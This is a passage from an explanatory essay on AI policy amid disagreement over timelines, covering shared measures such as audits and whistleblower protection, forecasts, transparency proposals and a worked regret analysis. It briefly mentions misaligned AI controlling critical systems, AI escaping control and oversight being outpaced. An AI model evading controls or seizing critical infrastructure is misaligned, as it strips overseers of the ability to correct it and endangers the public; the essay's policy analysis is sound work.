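| Measure | Why the AI 2027 team supports it | Why Narayanan and Kapoor support it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors test models during and after training | A model could become dangerous inside a company before its release | Society can correct problems only if people outside the companies know about them |
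| Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Employees may be the first to see a dangerous acceleration | Employees can report broken rules without the government restricting research |
| Technical expertise in government | Officials may have only months to react | Officials can help hospitals, software owners and others to build defences |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | A misaligned system with that much power could cause a catastrophe | AI can fail badly in rare situations, and people should stay in charge |
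| A watch for secret, rapid self-improvement | It could lead quickly to superintelligence | Secrecy would obstruct oversight even if progress then hit other limits |

Both sides also think that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, and that companies should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect external controls on AI to keep helping, but the AI 2027 team expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI 2027 team might also eventually let AI make important decisions, once it had been rigorously proven safe.

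The writers also agree about what an early arrival would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone developed and deployed "strong AGI" (roughly, advanced AI) within the next decade, their "normal technology" view would have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this, because they think AI would need long experience of the real world to become that capable.

The agreement is weaker on details. The essay doesn't explain what should happen when an auditor finds a model unsafe, which is where most of the political argument begins. Its rule about critical systems would also need a precise definition. Google's agents reportedly controlled part of the computing resources for its next models by November 2026, which is close to the control over data centres that all six writers had opposed.

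### How the shared forecasts have fared

The group thought that, by 2027 or 2028, a single AI system might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It thought the same could happen on ARC-AGI, a series of tests of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. In April 2026, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still placed the best models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2.

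By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that test. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, it scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Progress on these tests is therefore at least as fast as the group expected. This doesn't settle the main dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how easily AI can do a job. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

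The forecast about science has fared worse. All six writers expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 2026) reported on an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof had 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

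AI is already producing major new mathematics, more than two years before the date in the forecast, although someone could argue that this discovery wasn't independent because Alpöge worked with Claude. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. Progress may be slower in fields that need experiments or looser judgment. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

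The group also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. When they wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. A year later, the AI 2027 team put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 at 35–65%, and anyone at the upper end of that range no longer shares the group's forecast. Other predictions were too cautious to be much of a test. For example, no one in the group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

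Narayanan and Kapoor haven't moved as far. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit laboratory in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) to study the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the obstacles that slow AI's effects. They still expect organisations to change slowly. The two sides probably disagree more about dates than when they wrote the essay, but that doesn't undo their agreement on policy. Someone whose median forecast moves from 2033 to 2028 has more reason to want auditors inside the companies, and someone who still expects decades of gradual change has as much reason as before.

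### Why transparency appeals to both sides

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had reached a similar agreement a year before the joint essay, in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote it in October 2024, soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill they disagreed about. Both were deeply uncertain about the next decade. They noted that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing had, while others expected AGI. They proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or a law could require:

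- A company would announce when it first found that a model had reached a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It wouldn't have to reveal how, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
- The company would publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It would publish a "safety case", its argument that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It could remove trade secrets first.
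- The law would protect employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks, using the final version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

No regulator would approve or reject the safety case. This probably made it easier for Ball to accept, since he doubts that officials would judge models well. For Kokotajlo, disclosure addresses the danger that a company could build a world-changing system almost entirely in secret.

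Disclosure can also help lawmakers decide what to do next, which is why Amodei wanted transparency laws first. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommends disclosure partly because people disagree about whether and when models could pose catastrophic risks. A disclosure rule leaves lawmakers free to adopt stricter rules later.

That value depends on having time to use the information. OpenAI's warning about Astra in August 2026 was close to the first disclosure that Ball and Kokotajlo had wanted, but the company judged the model safe enough to release 25 days later. Congress would have struggled to respond in that time, even with full information.

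An earlier example comes from Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, pointed out that Anthropic had no plan for reaching, by 2026, the level of security that AGI would require, though its chief executive was predicting AGI by that date. The gap remained even though outsiders could see it.

### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for making decisions when people can't agree on the odds. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual approach, in which analysts predict the future and choose the best action for that prediction. People may then argue about the prediction instead of looking for solutions, or trust it too much and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

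In robust decision-making, analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures and identify the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan and test it again, to find one that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures.

A water agency in Southern California used the method to re-examine a 2005 plan that had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in nearly 120 of 200 simulated futures, mainly because of a combination of less rain, less rainwater reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. RAND then tested a version that kept the same early steps but had the agency check supply against demand every five years and act if the gap became too large. This version failed in about 30 futures. Adding more water recycling and more storage for dry years reduced the number to 25, and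 the agency chose that plan. The analysis helped the agency win support even from customers who doubted climate change.

A legislature could likewise seek support from people who doubt short timelines by showing them that a plan also works if AI arrives late. But checking every five years works for a water shortage that develops slowly, while an AI system could go from harmless to dangerous between reviews. Analysts also understand rivers and aquifers far better than how AI might escape control, and running a poor model thousands of times doesn't make it reliable.

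RAND researchers have so far applied the idea to AI mostly through judgment. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. These investments would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from a completely different technical approach. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues that the United States should try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep as many long-term options as possible. The strategy does not aim to win a race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

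*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that companies' safety policies control one company's decisions well but adapt poorly to wider shocks, and that few proposals address coordination and crisis management. The joint essay mostly neglects these too. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a plan for who should warn potential victims and who could order a system offline would have been useful regardless of anyone's timeline.

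### A worked example with regret

A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced in that future. One way to choose a policy without assigning probabilities to the futures is to pick the one whose largest regret is smallest. The losses below are illustrative and combine harm from AI with the costs of regulation. Regrets are in brackets.

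| Policy | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 10 years | No arrival within 25 years | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early action | 100 (80) | 40 (30) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Reporting and audits | 50 (30) | 15 (5) | 5 (5) | **30** |
| Licensing with power to block | 20 (0) | 10 (0) | 40 (40) | 40 |

Reporting and audits have the lowest worst-case regret, although they aren't the best policy in any column. If AI arrives in three years, a government that chose them loses 50 when it could have lost only 20, so its regret is 30. Licensing does better in the first two futures, but its regret is 40 in a future where doing nothing would have led to no loss.

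Unlike the expected-value model of starting now or later, this method doesn't need probabilities, but they help show why reporting is a good compromise. A legislator who gives the three futures chances of 50%, 30% and 20% expects a loss of 21 from licensing, 30.5 from reporting and 62 from doing nothing. Another who gives them chances of 2%, 10% and 88% expects losses of 36.6, 6.9 and 6.0. The first therefore prefers licensing and the second prefers doing nothing. Agreeing to reporting would raise the first legislator's expected loss by only 9.5 and the second's by 0.9, compared with their first choices. If one got their first choice instead, the other's expected loss would rise by much more: 30.6 for the second legislator under licensing, or 41 for the first if nothing were done.

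The result is sensitive to the assumed losses. Licensing would have the lower maximum regret if its loss when AI doesn't arrive within 25 years were below 30, so the choice between the two policies could depend on how efficiently the licensing office works. The same would be true if every loss in the three-year column were more than a third larger. Someone who thinks early advanced AI could cause human extinction would increase those losses by far more than a third.

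Adding a policy that nobody chooses can even change the answer. Suppose the legislature also considers a pause, with losses of 5, 10 and 70. The smallest loss in the three-year column is now 5 instead of 20, which raises reporting's maximum regret to 45. Licensing's stays at 40, so licensing now wins, although neither policy has changed. This is a serious defect in the method, because a politician could alter the result by adding an extreme proposal to the list.

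Other rules avoid that problem. One is "robust satisficing", which Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) assess in *Tough enough?* and which favours policies with acceptable results across a wide range of futures. Lawmakers can apply it without agreeing on a date, but they still have to agree on how much harm they can tolerate. If the legislature can accept a loss of up to 50, both reporting and licensing qualify. If it can accept only 40, only licensing does.

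### Clark's objection

Low-regret measures can still be far too weak if powerful AI arrives soon. In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark listed several "no regret" actions he had supported because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. They were outside testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He then asked whether these would be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not!"

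Clark also described stronger actions that people might regret if AI arrived later. Extreme security could protect a laboratory from spies and hackers, but it could also slow research and make work there miserable, and companies might later abandon it. Mandatory testing before release would add delay and could provoke the kind of backlash that SB 1047 faced. Dramatic demonstrations of misuse might persuade politicians, but if the predicted harm didn't follow, people could ignore later warnings. The demonstrations could also give criminals ideas.

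Clark's worry is, in effect, that the regret table's loss of 50 for reporting and audits is too low if AI arrives in three years. If reporting and audits prevented very little harm and the loss was 80, their regret would be 60, and licensing would be the better choice. The two policies tie when the loss is 60. The case for modest measures therefore depends on evidence that they reduce danger by themselves, as well as on their low cost.

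Some of Clark's "no regret" actions are also disputed. More chips and electricity would probably help a country under long timelines, but they could bring advanced AI sooner, and someone who already expects it within three years might deeply regret that. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol, held by the Federation and the Future of Life Institute to discuss which "no-regrets" actions the government could take. Participants in such a discussion need to specify which futures they have considered, since an action that is harmless in one can be dangerous in another.

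Sarma and colleagues accept much of Clark's point. They warn that if AI arrives as early as some company leaders predict, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time. They advise governments to start immediately and prioritise whatever they can do quickly. They would base security measures on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building a testing system too early. Governments could wait for observable effects before adjusting job policies, though they would have to prepare the funding and retraining programmes in advance.

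### Measures that remain contested

Neither the joint essay nor Ball and Kokotajlo's article proposes licensing, a pause or a government power to block training. These measures could prevent more harm than disclosure would if dangerous AI is close, but they could do more damage if it isn't.

Someone with a 25-year median would expect licensing to be a burden for a long time before it prevented the harm it was meant for. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can easily underestimate the downsides of premature regulation, which are often diffuse and delayed, while the harms of being unprepared are vivid.

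A pause is harder still to justify under long timelines because its main drawback begins immediately. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training. That power could do much less harm than a pause if the government rarely used it, but officials might use it badly or for political reasons under any timeline. Court review and short time limits, like those on suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act, would therefore address more of the disagreement than a better forecast would.

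Even transparency is controversial in its strongest forms. Ball and Kokotajlo asked companies to publish documents. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario that the AI 2027 team recommends, goes further and considers who should see algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to data centres. It aims to support an agreement between the United States and China that doesn't require either to trust the other. Such access could provide much stronger evidence that nobody was secretly training a dangerous model, but it might also help a rival steal valuable technology. Someone with a long timeline could readily support publishing safety cases but reject this kind of access.

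A contested measure can become more acceptable, as mandatory testing has. Clark considered it potentially regrettable in 2025, but by mid-2026 Anthropic wanted a law requiring it, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought that government testing before release could help. They still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a model that fails a test.
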